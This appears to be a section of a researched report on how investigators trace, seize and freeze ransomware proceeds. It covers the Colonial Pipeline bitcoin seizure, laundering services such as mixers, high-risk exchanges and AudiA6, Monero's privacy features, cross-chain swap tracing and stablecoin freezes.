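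If the coins are at an exchange, the exchange holds the keys, so investigators need only a freeze request and a court order. In January 2021 the FBI applied for a warrant to seize everything in one Binance account in its investigation of NetWalker, a ransomware group. That month the government seized $454,530.19 in cryptocurrency from the group, according to *Feds seize $2.3M in cryptocurrency wallet*. This method works only if the exchange cooperates and the customer hasn't yet withdrawn the coins. Some stablecoin issuers can also freeze their tokens outside an exchange, but bitcoin has no issuer to do this.

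Police can also get the keys by seizing whatever stores them, which may be a laptop, a small hardware wallet, or a paper list of words from which software can recompute every key. Officers usually need to search the owner's home, so the method works mainly in countries that also make arrests. Even if they find the device, they may still need the password. When Canadian police searched the home of Sebastien Vachon-Desjardins, a NetWalker affiliate, in January 2021, they recovered 719 bitcoin, then worth over $20 million.

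American law allows all three without a prior conviction. An FBI agent's affidavit in the Colonial Pipeline case (FBI, 2021) sets out the rules. The government can take anything traceable to computer hacking and any property involved in money laundering. A judge can sign the warrant in any district where the government could bring the forfeiture case, and officers can carry it out in any other district or send it to a foreign government under a treaty. If the coins have risen in value, the government can take the gain too. Prosecutors bring a civil forfeiture case against the property, so they don't need to know who owns it.

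### Colonial Pipeline's 75 bitcoin

Colonial Pipeline reported the DarkSide attack to the FBI on about 7 May 2021 and gave it the payment address the next day. An FBI agent traced the payment with a blockchain explorer, a free website for searching the transaction ledger.

| Date in 2021 | What happened to the coins |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The ransom address received 75.0005 bitcoin |
| 8 May | The coins passed through two more addresses |
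| 8 May | One transaction divided 75 bitcoin into 11.25 and 63.75 |
| 9 May | The holder of the 63.75 sent exactly 63.7 to another address, and about 0.05 returned to the address that had paid |
| 27 May | The 63.7 moved again, together with coins from at least 23 other addresses, 69.6 bitcoin in all |
| 7 June | A judge signed the warrant, and the FBI took 63.7 bitcoin |

The 8 May transaction split the ransom 15% to 85%. Fees had reduced the ransom to 74.99998307 bitcoin, and the transaction added 0.00001693 from an earlier transfer to make exactly 75. DarkSide probably used software that calculated the commission on the agreed ransom.

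The transfer of 27 May is an example of co-spending. Wolfram's *DarkSide Update* (2022) shows that it had 24 separate inputs, so whoever made it probably controlled all 24 addresses. They might have been collecting ransoms from several victims.

The FBI took only the 63.7 bitcoin that it could trace to Colonial and left the other 5.9 at the address. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, and the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver both concluded that the 63.7 was the affiliate's share. The operators kept their 15%, which ISACA's *Did the FBI Hack Bitcoin?* traced to an address that held 107.8 bitcoin and had collected commissions from several other payments.

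In October 2021, the day after Reuters reported the operation against REvil, Elliptic's *DarkSide bitcoins on the move following government cyberattack against REvil ransomware group* (2021) reported that $7 million of DarkSide's bitcoin was moving for the first time since May. That was probably the same 107.8 bitcoin, at about $65,000 each. DarkSide had received just over $90 million from about 50 victims, so the FBI's most famous seizure took about 2.5% of the group's ransoms.

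The FBI recovered 85% of the coins but only 53% of their original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin fell by over a third in a month. The 75 bitcoin were worth about $4.3 million on 8 May, or $57,300 each, by the FBI's calculation. The 63.7 recovered were worth about $2.3 million on 7 June, or $36,100 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. At the May price, they would have been worth about $3.65 million.

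### How did the FBI get the key?

The agent wrote only that the FBI in the Northern District of California had the private key. A bitcoin private key is a 256-bit number, far too large to guess, so the FBI almost certainly obtained a copy. Weaver said that the phrase about obtaining the key was "doing a lot of work". Some people took the seizure to mean that the FBI had broken bitcoin's encryption, and ISACA's analyst noted that cryptocurrency prices fell after the announcement.

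The warrant stated that the property was in the Northern District of California. According to Vice's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins?*, this suggested that the FBI might have served a warrant on a company there, such as a host whose server contained the wallet. That is possible, but the wording is weak evidence for it, because the agent could have described the coins as being in that district if the FBI's San Francisco office already had the key, wherever the key came from.

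ISACA's analyst offered another explanation. Investigators can watch many computers on the bitcoin network to see which internet address first broadcast a transaction, then go to the company that hosts that address. He found several American addresses that might have sent DarkSide's transactions. But the first computer seen broadcasting a transaction may only be relaying it for someone else, and he acknowledged that this part of his account was speculative.

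DarkSide's own statement doesn't settle the matter. In mid-May the group told affiliates that it had lost its servers and that someone had moved its money to an unknown account, according to Krebs on Security (2021). If the police did this, they might have found the affiliate's key on the same servers. But the Colonial coins did not move between 9 and 27 May, so they were not part of the money DarkSide said it had lost. The operators' coins did not move until October, just as news of the REvil operation broke. Nervous criminals are more likely than the police to have moved them then, so DarkSide may have invented the theft to avoid paying its affiliates, as ALPHV's operators did with a fake seizure notice three years later.

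Two of the transfers are also unexplained. The agent did not say who combined the coins on 27 May. If the FBI did, it already controlled all 24 addresses, and the 63.7 bitcoin were safe well before the warrant. If the affiliate did, the FBI obtained the key to his new address within 11 days. Then, about eight minutes after the FBI took its 63.7 bitcoin, someone who must have had the same key moved the remaining 5.9 to a different address. It may have been an agent securing coins that the warrant did not cover, or the affiliate saving what was left. If it was the affiliate, the FBI took its share only minutes before he moved the rest, which would explain why investigators are so reluctant to describe their methods.

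### What authorities have recovered

The table lists the main recoveries with a published value, including some from criminals who supplied or worked with ransomware groups.

| Date | Taken from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | NetWalker | $454,530 |
| January 2021 | Sebastien Vachon-Desjardins, NetWalker affiliate | 719 bitcoin, over $20 million |
| June 2021 | DarkSide affiliate, Colonial Pipeline ransom | 63.7 bitcoin, $2.3 million |
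| November 2021 | Yevgeniy Polyanin, alleged REvil affiliate | About $6 million |
| July 2022 | Money launderer's account, Maastricht University ransom | About €500,000 |
| August 2023 | Qakbot, a loader | $8.6 million |
| May 2025 | Loader operators, Operation Endgame | €3.5 million |
| By July 2026 | Angelo Martino, negotiator and BlackCat affiliate | $10 million, including assets other than coins |

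The Colonial recovery had lost value when the price of bitcoin fell, but Maastricht University gained from a rise. The university paid about €200,000 in bitcoin in 2019. Dutch police later froze an account in Ukraine holding about €40,000 of the ransom, and by 2022 those coins were worth more than the university had paid.

The table leaves out money that authorities have frozen but not yet taken. This includes LockBit's exchange accounts and most of the €270 million claimed for Operation Endgame, a total that covers far more than ransoms. A freeze stops a criminal from spending the money, but a court still has to decide who gets it.

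The recoveries from 2021 to 2023 total a little under $40 million. That is roughly 1% of the $3.8 billion or so in ransom payments that Chainalysis estimates for 2019 to 2023, as listed by Cable and colleagues. The table probably misses some smaller seizures, but doubling the recoveries would raise the share to only 2%. The share was highest in 2021, when authorities recovered about 3% of that year's $983 million. Most of that came from a search of one affiliate's home, without which the 2021 share falls below 1%.

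Seizures have taken nearly everything from some affiliates, but the amounts seized are too small to make ransomware unprofitable for the rest. An affiliate who expected to lose 1% of his income to seizures would care far more about the 20% commission his operators take.

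## Laundering services as points of control

Authorities have seized only about 1% of ransom money, so they have also attacked the services that turn the rest into spendable money. A ransomware affiliate can hold bitcoin without anyone's help, but few landlords or car dealers accept it. To cash out a large ransom, he needs a buyer who has that much money and will not ask where the coins came from.

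### Where the money goes

American banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counted more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments over the three years, with 97% of the reported transactions in bitcoin. The attackers overwhelmingly collected the money in unhosted wallets, whose owners hold the private keys themselves, and then used exchanges to launder it.

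Between 600 and 760 services receive ransomware money each year, according to TRM Labs' *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6* (2026). But in each year from 2020 to 2025, the top five took between 42% and 57% of the money that criminals cashed out. TRM says this is because few services have enough ready money, are reliable and tolerate crime. The top five's share fell to 42% in 2023, after police action against several of them, and was back at 51% in 2025.

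| Destination | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised exchanges | 39% of ransomware proceeds, 2024 | 37%, four-year average |
| Mixers | $48 million, 2024 | $152 million, 2021 |
| Cross-chain bridges, which move value between blockchains | $100 million, 2025 | Under $50 million, 2021 |

The exchange figures are from Chainalysis, as reported in Coinspeaker's *Ransomware Extortion Falls 35% in 2024 Crackdowns and Resistance Rise*, and the others are from TRM Labs. TRM's *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* reports that mixer use fell another 37% in 2025. If TRM measured both years the same way, mixers received only about $30 million in 2025.

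The table has no row for high-risk exchanges, which do little or no identity checking. Their share is hard to estimate because some of them operate through accounts at mainstream exchanges, so part of the 39% had probably passed through a launderer first. These estimates, like the ransom totals, tend to be revised upward. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's figure for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 to $46.1 billion, from the $24.2 billion published a year earlier.

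Chainalysis found that ransomware criminals cashed out less than ever in 2024. TechTarget's *Chainalysis records 35% decrease in ransom payments in 2024* reported that many kept their coins in personal wallets because they were unsure where the money would be safe.

### Mixers with an operator

An ordinary mixer takes in customers' coins, deducts a fee and pays out different coins to new addresses. Outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit, but the mixer's own system has to keep a record of the match, at least until it has paid the customer. Mixers often promise to delete these records, but customers cannot check that they do, and police who seize the server may be able to work out who was paid what.

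German and American authorities shut down the mixer ChipMixer in March 2023 and seized four servers, seven terabytes of data and about €44 million in bitcoin. Past customers had to worry about their records, and some also lost coins. The US Justice Department said that ChipMixer had processed more than $3 billion since 2017, including about $17 million from ransomware. That is less than 1% of the total, though the department could count only the payments it had traced.

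The US Treasury sanctioned another mixer, Sinbad, in November 2023, mainly for laundering money that North Korean hackers had stolen. The FBI and the Dutch and Finnish authorities seized its website. Sinbad had opened in late 2022, a few months after the Treasury sanctioned a mixer called Blender. In January 2025, American prosecutors charged three Russians over the two services. Mixers can evidently rebrand as easily as ransomware groups. Even so, ransomware money going into mixers fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2024. Chainalysis linked the decline to sanctions and police action, according to CFO Dive.

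### Tornado Cash and software without an operator

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, and keeps a secret code. Later, anyone who can prove they know a valid code can withdraw the same amount to a new address, and the proof does not reveal which deposit the code belongs to. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the core programs, so no operator can hand over records or switch them off.

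In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and listed the blockchain addresses of its programs. Six users sued. The law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

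The authorities could still prosecute the people who wrote the software. Prosecutors accused one developer, Roman Storm, of running the website through which most people used Tornado Cash and of profiting from criminal customers. His lawyers answered that he had published software and could not control what strangers did with it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions, so prosecutors could seek a new trial on both. In May 2024 a Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

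The programs will keep running whatever happens to either man. TRM has recently seen Akira's ransom money, which totaled about $150 million in 2025, move through a bridge into Tornado Cash. Exchanges can refuse coins withdrawn from Tornado Cash because the ledger shows every withdrawal, but they have had less legal reason to do so since the delisting.

### High-risk exchanges

An exchange has owners, staff, bank accounts and servers, so the authorities have more to act against. The table shows four cases. The shares come from the US Treasury for SUEX and Garantex, Europol for Bitzlato and the US Justice Department for Cryptex. They are not comparable because each body counted different transactions.

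| Exchange | Illicit money alleged | Action | What customers used next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUEX | Over 40% of known transactions | US sanctions, September 2021 | Chatex, a linked service, until US sanctions in November 2021 |
| Bitzlato | About 46% of assets exchanged | Arrests and server seizures, January 2023 | Garantex was still open |
| Cryptex | Almost a third of traced bitcoin | US sanctions and website seizure, September 2024 | Garantex was still open |
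| Garantex | Over $100 million, about 0.1% of its total volume | US sanctions, April 2022; seizure, March 2025 | Grinex |

SUEX did much of its trading through accounts at larger exchanges. Sanctions work well against a business like that, because the larger exchanges have American customers and banks and will close its accounts. Bitzlato was instead exposed through its servers, which French authorities could reach, and its main owner, whom the FBI arrested in Miami.

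Cryptex, the exchange linked to the Russian detentions of October 2024, had received more than $51 million in ransomware proceeds, according to the Treasury. In September 2024, the Justice Department's *Two Russian nationals charged in connection with operating billion-dollar money laundering services* announced the seizure of three exchanges' websites and charges against a Russian accused of running several laundering services. The same month, German police seized 47 Russian-language exchanges that did not check identities, and told the exchanges' customers that investigators had their data. FinTech Intel reported that these actions made it harder for ransomware criminals to launder their money.

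Garantex is the best evidence that sanctions alone may not be enough. It worked from Moscow, its customers wanted rubles, and it stayed open for almost three years after the Treasury sanctioned it. American prosecutors estimated that it had processed at least $96 billion since 2019. The 0.1% in the table is certainly too low, because the Treasury counted only money it had linked to known criminals. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's domains and servers, and the issuer of the stablecoin Tether froze about $28 million of its funds. Garantex suspended its services, and police in India arrested one of its alleged administrators while he was on holiday there.

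Garantex's replacement, Grinex, was ready almost at once. Garantex's customers regained access to their balances there through a new token tied to the ruble. The Treasury, which sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, said that Garantex employees had created it and that it had moved billions of dollars within a few months.

### Brokers who pay in cash

Over-the-counter brokers trade coins directly with customers at an agreed price, without a public exchange. Many are legitimate, but others run cash networks, which Britain's National Crime Agency described in December 2024 when it made Operation Destabilise public.

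The operation targeted two linked Russian-speaking networks, Smart and TGR. Their couriers collected cash from drug gangs in Britain and gave the gangs cryptocurrency of the same value. Some of that cryptocurrency came from cybercriminals, and the networks could pay them with cash held in another country, so no money had to cross a border through a bank. According to the US Treasury, Smart's alleged head, Ekaterina Zhdanova, had laundered more than $2.3 million in suspected ransoms for a Ryuk affiliate.

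By December 2024 the police had made 84 arrests and seized more than £20 million in cash and cryptocurrency. A year later the total had risen to 128 arrests. Most of the networks' business was unrelated to ransomware, so they could lose ransomware customers without much damage. A network like this also has no website to seize, and the people easiest to arrest are couriers, whom it can replace.

Such networks have become a large part of criminal finance. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the $82 billion or more laundered in cryptocurrency in 2025. These totals cover every kind of crime, and Chainalysis's ransomware figure for that year was only about 1% of the $82 billion.

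### AudiA6

On 10 June 2026 police in Batumi, Georgia, arrested Ruslan Tkachuk, a Ukrainian, and Alexander Ledenev, a Russian, as alleged administrators of AudiA6, which advertised itself on criminal forums as a mixer. According to FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), which reproduces Europol's announcement, customers made contact through a private messaging service and sent in their coins. About an hour later they received other coins, less a commission of 3% to 10%.

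The group moved the money through thousands of accounts at ordinary exchanges, opened with stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to these accounts. Many led to Russian-speaking intermediaries the group had recruited for this purpose. Europol published 19 internet domains that the group had used for its email addresses, so that exchanges could find and close the accounts.

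The case drew on Polish and American investigations. Polish police arrested a Ukrainian linked to the group in September 2025 and found other members through his devices. US federal agents made six undercover transactions between December 2022 and May 2026. In some of them, the agents told the operators that the money was criminal, and the operators agreed to process it, according to TRM. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) says that Georgian police detained the two men on an alert from Polish prosecutors, sent through Interpol. American prosecutors want them extradited to Pennsylvania, where each faces up to 20 years in prison.

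Police also seized more than 30 servers, 25 domains, over 80 vehicles and several properties. They froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency and seized another €86,000, together about 0.2% of the €336 million that AudiA6 is suspected of laundering between 2022 and 2025. At its published rates, the group would have earned €10 million to €34 million in commission, so the vehicles and properties may be worth more than the cryptocurrency.

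The €336 million should be read with caution, because investigators have not traced most of the money to a crime. IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) gives a similar total of $389.7 million for everything deposited in AudiA6's wallets since 2021, or about 10,333 bitcoin. Only 393 of those bitcoin, worth $19.2 million when they arrived, came directly from known criminal sources, though more came indirectly. Even so, a service that openly offered to launder cryptocurrency probably had few honest customers.

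TRM linked $79 million of AudiA6's money to known illicit sources, including $63 million from ransomware. It identified 20 ransomware groups among AudiA6's customers.

| Group | Sent to AudiA6 |
|---|---|
| ALPHV | $9.1 million |
| Qilin | $7.1 million |
| LockBit | $4.4 million |
| Chaos and BlackSuit | $3.65 million |
| RansomHub | $976,000 |
| Akira | $386,000 |
| The Gentlemen | About $100,000 |

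The traced deposits are small for the groups concerned, although Europol called AudiA6 a central hub for ransomware criminals. According to FinCEN, American firms reported about $395 million in payments to ALPHV between 2022 and 2024, and the traced deposits equal about 2% of that. ALPHV's affiliates must have had other ways to cash out, and they would have lost little if AudiA6 had closed earlier.

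AudiA6 opened in 2021, before the actions against the exchanges Cryptex and Garantex. However, *Europol Disrupts AudiA6 Crypto Laundering Service* (2026), from Arete, a company that helps ransomware victims, presents it as emerging after them. TRM found that AudiA6's total volume peaked in 2023 and fell in the two years when those exchanges closed. But the illicit share of its deposits grew from under 1% in 2022 to over 6% in 2024, so some displaced criminals may have moved there while other customers left.

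### Does closing a service raise the price?

If closures made laundering scarce, the remaining services could charge more. There is little public evidence on prices. iTnews found an AudiA6 advertisement from September 2022 with a 3% fee (*AudiA6 crypto launderers arrested, network taken down by police*). A complaint published later cites an advertisement with a fee of up to 5%, and the police give a range of 3% to 10% over the life of the service. Neither the 5% nor the 10% has a public date, so these figures are equally consistent with a price rise after 2022 and with AudiA6 always having charged more for some coins or customers.

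Chainalysis concluded in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* that action against hosting, laundering and other services in 2025 had raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing attacks. It did not give a price for laundering, but the shift to bridges and the unspent coins in personal wallets suggest that cashing out became harder or riskier.

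A large rise in laundering fees would reduce an affiliate's income but is unlikely to make him stop. He usually pays the operators $200,000 of a $1 million ransom. If the launderer's fee on the remaining $800,000 rose from 3% to 10%, he would pay $56,000 more and still keep $720,000.

The records may matter more than the effect on prices. An affiliate who laundered money through AudiA6 in 2023 cannot undo those transactions, and police now have the service's servers. Australian police say that part of a ransom an Australian business paid in 2024 went through the service, and they are still investigating the group that attacked the business.

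## Where tracing stops and freezing begins: Monero, cross-chain swaps and stablecoins

Police who seize a laundering service such as AudiA6 may find records showing whose coins went where. The cryptocurrency Monero hides payments without any such service, so investigators have no operator to arrest or database to copy. Yet victims have paid nearly all known ransoms in bitcoin. Criminals also move money between blockchains, which makes it harder to trace, though investigators often still can. Some criminals hold stablecoins, which the issuing company can freeze.

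### What Monero's ledger hides

A bitcoin transaction shows where the money came from, which address received it and how much was sent. Monero hides each of these with a different technique.

Ring signatures hide the source of a Monero payment. When someone spends an output, their wallet picks 15 other outputs from the ledger as decoys and lists all 16 together in a ring. The signature proves that the spender owns one of the 16 without revealing which. Stealth addresses hide the recipient, because the sender creates a new one-time address for each payment and only the recipient can recognise it as theirs. RingCT hides the amount while still letting the network check that the sender has not created coins from nothing.

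An investigator who traces a Monero payment backwards has 16 possible sources after one step, up to 256 after two and up to 4,096 after three.

### What investigators can still infer

Early Monero was much easier to trace, partly because wallets could send payments without decoys. An analyst knew that an output sent that way had been spent, and could cross it off every ring in which it later appeared as a decoy. That might leave another ring with only one possible source, which the analyst could then cross off elsewhere. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) calls this a chain reaction. Two studies in 2017 used such methods to trace most of the transactions made up to then.

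Monero's developers then changed the rules, and Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, tested whether the old methods still worked. Other projects had started rival coins by copying Monero's ledger, so someone who owned an output before the copy could spend it on both ledgers, with different decoys each time. The output that appeared in both rings was probably the real one. This exposed only a small number of payments, but the researchers checked the older methods against them and found that they did little better than random guessing on recent transactions.

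Wallet software that picks decoys badly can still produce a ring with an unusual mix of output ages, which helps an analyst tell the decoys from the real output. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of a different privacy tool, concludes from the Monero research that the real number of candidates is often smaller than the official one.

Investigators can also watch a coin's network to see which computer first sends out a transaction, as ISACA's analyst suggested the FBI might have done in the Colonial Pipeline case. Monero makes this harder because a computer first sends its own new transactions to only one or two others. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026) studies how an observer might still find the origin, even when the computers communicate over Tor. It also cites earlier work that found unusual behaviour among Monero computers, which suggests that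 someone is already monitoring the network. If investigators found the origin, they would have an internet address, but would still need the company that provides it to identify the customer.

No public court case has tested Monero tracing as thoroughly as the Sterlingov case tested Chainalysis's Reactor program. A one-in-16 guess would be far too weak to justify a seizure warrant on its own, but it could support other evidence, such as exchange records showing that a suspect sold Monero soon after a ransom payment.

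### The planned end of decoys

Monero's developers plan to replace rings with FCMP++. According to *Launch of the FCMP++ Alpha Stressnet* (2025), a spender would prove that he owns one of the ledger's more than 150 million outputs, instead of one of 16. Crossing off decoys would no longer help trace new payments, because there would be no short list to narrow down. Older payments would keep their rings, and exchanges would still have records of their customers.

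The change has taken longer than planned. Early in 2026, Monero.how reported a mid-year target. The developers had to launch one of their test networks twice to fix a bug, according to *jeffro256 full-time development 2026Q2* (2026), a progress report by one of them. In November, HeadTopics' *Zcash and Monero Upgrade Privacy Infrastructure Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the security company zkSecurity had finished an audit but the upgrade still had no confirmed date.

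### Why victims still pay in bitcoin

In 2021 FinCEN noticed that ransomware groups were increasingly asking for privacy coins, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Releases New Report on Ransomware Trends* (2021). Few victims paid that way. For 2022 to 2024, FinCEN lists 3,489 ransom payments in bitcoin, worth about $2.0 billion, and 55 in Monero, worth about $25.8 million. Monero made up about 1.5% of the payments and 1.3% of the money.

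These figures cover only what American financial firms noticed and reported, and a Monero ransom is probably harder to notice because a firm can't tell from the payment address who else has paid it. But Monero's true share of the money would reach 10% only if the firms had missed more than seven times as much Monero as they reported.

The victim's difficulties probably explain most of the gap. A company under attack may have only days to buy more than a million dollars' worth of coins, and almost any exchange sells bitcoin. At late November 2026 prices, the Tampa company's ransom would have taken about 2,800 Monero coins. A purchase that large can push up the price in a small market, and the criminal's sale can push it back down. A negotiator is also less likely to find out whether a Monero address belongs to someone under sanctions. Few victims took any discounts that groups offered for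 paying in Monero.

Monero is also becoming harder to buy and sell. Binance dropped it in 2024, and Kraken stopped supporting it in most of Europe later that year. The exchange MEXC suspended ordinary Monero trading in early November 2026, and on 26 November KuCoin said it would stop trading the coin on 30 November. Monero's price fell from about $625 on 3 November to about $450 on the day of KuCoin's announcement, according to Castro, in *Privacy coins face diverging fortunes as KuCoin moves to drop Monero*. A ransom collected in Monero on 3 November would have lost 28% of its value by then. Bitcoin's price can also fall this sharply, as the Colonial recovery showed, but its owners have many more places to sell.

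Some of this pressure comes from regulators. In 2018 Japan's financial regulator urged exchanges to drop privacy coins, and South Korea and Dubai have restricted them. From 10 July 2027 an EU regulation will forbid cryptocurrency companies to keep accounts that hide transactions through "anonymity-enhancing coins". The ban covers coins with optional privacy features, so it may apply to Zcash.

Supporters of Zcash answer that its owners can give an auditor or the police a "viewing key", which reveals their transactions. Castro quotes this argument from the head of research at Grayscale, which sells a Zcash fund and so has money at stake. It is still disputed whether a viewing key would satisfy the regulation. Regulation also may not explain every exchange's decision to delist a coin. Coin Insider's *KuCoin to Delist Monero, Ending Trading and Loan Support* notes that KuCoin cited its own policies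 and no specific legal requirement.

The EU rule will make Monero harder for European victims to buy and for criminals to sell. Criminals can still use it, because the rule will not stop anyone from keeping it in a private wallet. If the rule affects ransoms at all, it will probably keep them in bitcoin, which investigators can trace.

### How a swap between ledgers breaks the trail

Bitcoin and Ethereum keep separate ledgers, and neither records transactions on the other. Someone can turn ether into bitcoin by sending it to a swap service, which pays out bitcoin from its own stock. The Ethereum ledger shows a payment to the service, and the Bitcoin ledger shows an apparently unrelated payment from it.

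Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *SoK* and found that how well analysts can match the two halves of a swap depends mainly on what evidence the service leaves. Some bridges write the same identifier on both ledgers, and one study that relied mostly on these identifiers matched 99.8% of about 80 million transactions. Other services keep their records private, so analysts have to compare amounts and times. A study of these services matched between 81% and 92% of transactions.

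Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) set out the comparison as a series of rules in *LOCARD*. Suppose 7.5 bitcoin arrive at an address at noon, and swaps through the service take no more than half an hour. If one bitcoin cost between 38.0 and 38.4 ether in the half hour before noon, and the analyst allows 1% for price movements, the original deposit was between about 282 and 291 ether. The analyst then removes any deposit that was worth less than 7.5 bitcoin when the sender made it, because a service does not pay out more than it takes in.

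Several deposits may still match a single bitcoin payment. If the analyst suspects that one person received several payments, he can trace the possible deposits for each one back on the Ethereum ledger. An address that helped to fund possible deposits for two or more of the payments probably belongs to that person.

The method works badly when customers can choose when to collect their money. On a bridge between Ethereum and another blockchain, Polygon, researchers matched more than 93% of deposits but under 68% of ordinary token withdrawals. The withdrawals left no distinctive mark on the ledger, and customers could collect them days later. The search window therefore grew from about 24 minutes to more than six days, which produced far too many possible matches. These percentages measure how many transactions the researchers matched, not how many matches were correct, and studies differ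 in how they checked correctness.

Programs that use language models to match transactions still need fixed rules. Zheng and colleagues describe a test scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrong matches. A program that let a model choose the matching transaction scored 0.71. One that used the model only to find the relevant data, and fixed rules to make the match, scored 0.97.

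### Services that do not check their customers

A perfect match leads an investigator only to an address on the second ledger. An ordinary exchange can usually tell the police who owns such an address, but many swap services cannot because they don't check their customers' identities.

ShapeShift, an early swap service, once published its swaps, which made them easy to trace. When it made identity checks compulsory, addresses linked to phishing and hacking stopped using it, making their last swap the day before the rule took effect. ShapeShift's other business also fell sharply. The checks evidently kept criminals away, but investigators lost a source of readable records, and the criminals may have moved to a service with no public records. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated in 2025 that more than $21.8 billion of illicit and high-risk money had passed through bridges, swap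 services and exchanges that did not check customers. "High-risk" is a broad category, so the criminal part could be much smaller.

Swaps into Monero are harder to trace. Monero's ledger hides the amount, so an analyst has no payout figure to compare with the deposit and depends on whatever records the swap service kept.

### The Bybit theft

The largest known cryptocurrency theft shows that analysts can reconstruct much of a crime yet may recover little of the money. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, including 401,000 ether then worth $1.07 billion. *RiskTagger* (2025) describes how they had tampered with the web page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of the wallet. The FBI blamed Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

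The thieves spread the money over many addresses and exchanged some of it for other tokens. *FlowShield* (2026) found that they then moved it mainly from Ethereum to Bitcoin through THORChain, a swap network run by many independent computers. Users don't have to identify themselves to THORChain, but its records link the deposit on one ledger to the payment on the other. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) used those records to match swaps directly, without guessing from amounts. The ten largest swaps it reconstructed apparently paid out around 7 bitcoin each. At that size, the thieves would have needed more than a thousand swaps to convert the stolen ether.

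THORChain therefore did little to hide the link between the two ledgers. The number of swaps made the money hard to keep up with, and once it was bitcoin at a private address, no company could freeze it. The published tests cover only samples of the laundering, so they do not show what share of the $1.5 billion analysts could trace to the end.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

Stablecoins are the opposite case, because the company that issues them keeps control of the tokens after selling them. A program on the blockchain records who owns each token and checks every transfer against a list of blocked addresses. The largest issuers are Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC). Once either company blocks an address, the owner cannot send that company's tokens from it. Tether can also destroy the tokens held there. By 2021 it had destroyed almost 44 million USDT, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021).

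Police forces, courts and sanctions offices can all ask an issuer to freeze funds, and an issuer can also act on its own judgement. The technical step is almost immediate. On 9 November 2026 Tether blocked five addresses holding 24.35 million USDT, and all five orders appeared in the same block of the Ethereum ledger, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). Outsiders usually cannot tell how long the issuer took to act on a request, and a delay can give the owner time to move the money. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) examined 123 blocked USDC addresses and found that 23 were already empty when the freeze took effect and another seven held less than $1,000.

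The amounts frozen are still far larger than anything authorities have recovered from ransomware. *StableAML* (2026) cites 2025 research that put the total at over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. In January 2026 Tether made its largest freeze yet, $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). That freeze was more than four times the ransom recoveries announced from 2021 to 2023.

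Probably little of the frozen money came directly from ransomware victims. FinCEN recorded only one ransom paid in Tether, for $125,000. A criminal who knows that a company could freeze the money has good reason to demand another currency. Freezes matter more when ransom money later passes through stablecoins, or when a laundering service holds its funds in them, as Garantex did.

### Mistakes and appeals

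A stablecoin issuer can freeze someone's money before any court has heard from the owner. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* compared 1,990 blocked USDT addresses with public documents and found 26 on the US sanctions list and another 121 in court records, about 7% in total. For USDC the share was 27%. The other freezes may reflect confidential police requests or reports of fraud, and 431 of the USDT addresses looked like phishing accounts. But the public cannot check the reasons for most freezes.

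Freezes can also hurt innocent people. Many users may keep tokens in one shared address, such as an automated trading pool, and blocking that address would freeze all of their tokens there. *CeFi vs. DeFi* raised this problem in 2021. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* adds that freezes depend on a company's discretion, although many users treat stablecoins as neutral money.

Circle's terms of service describe "Blocked Addresses" and reserve the right to freeze USDC held there. This gives users notice, but it does not help someone whom Circle blocks by mistake. By 2021 Tether had unblocked only 8 of the 449 addresses it had blocked. That could mean that it made few mistakes or that owners had little chance of getting them corrected.

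The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. Each order must identify the tokens or accounts concerned and be open to review or appeal. If an issuer froze tokens on its own initiative, their owner would have no such order to appeal against.

### Three kinds of money compared

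| | Bitcoin | Monero | USDT and USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Yes, amounts and addresses are public | Rarely, from decoy errors, network monitoring or exchange records | Yes, amounts and addresses are public |
| Freezable | Only while an exchange or other company holds it | Only while an exchange or other company holds it | Yes, at any address |
| Easily spent | Yes, though large criminal sums need a launderer | Less so as exchanges drop it | Yes, unless the issuer blocks the address |
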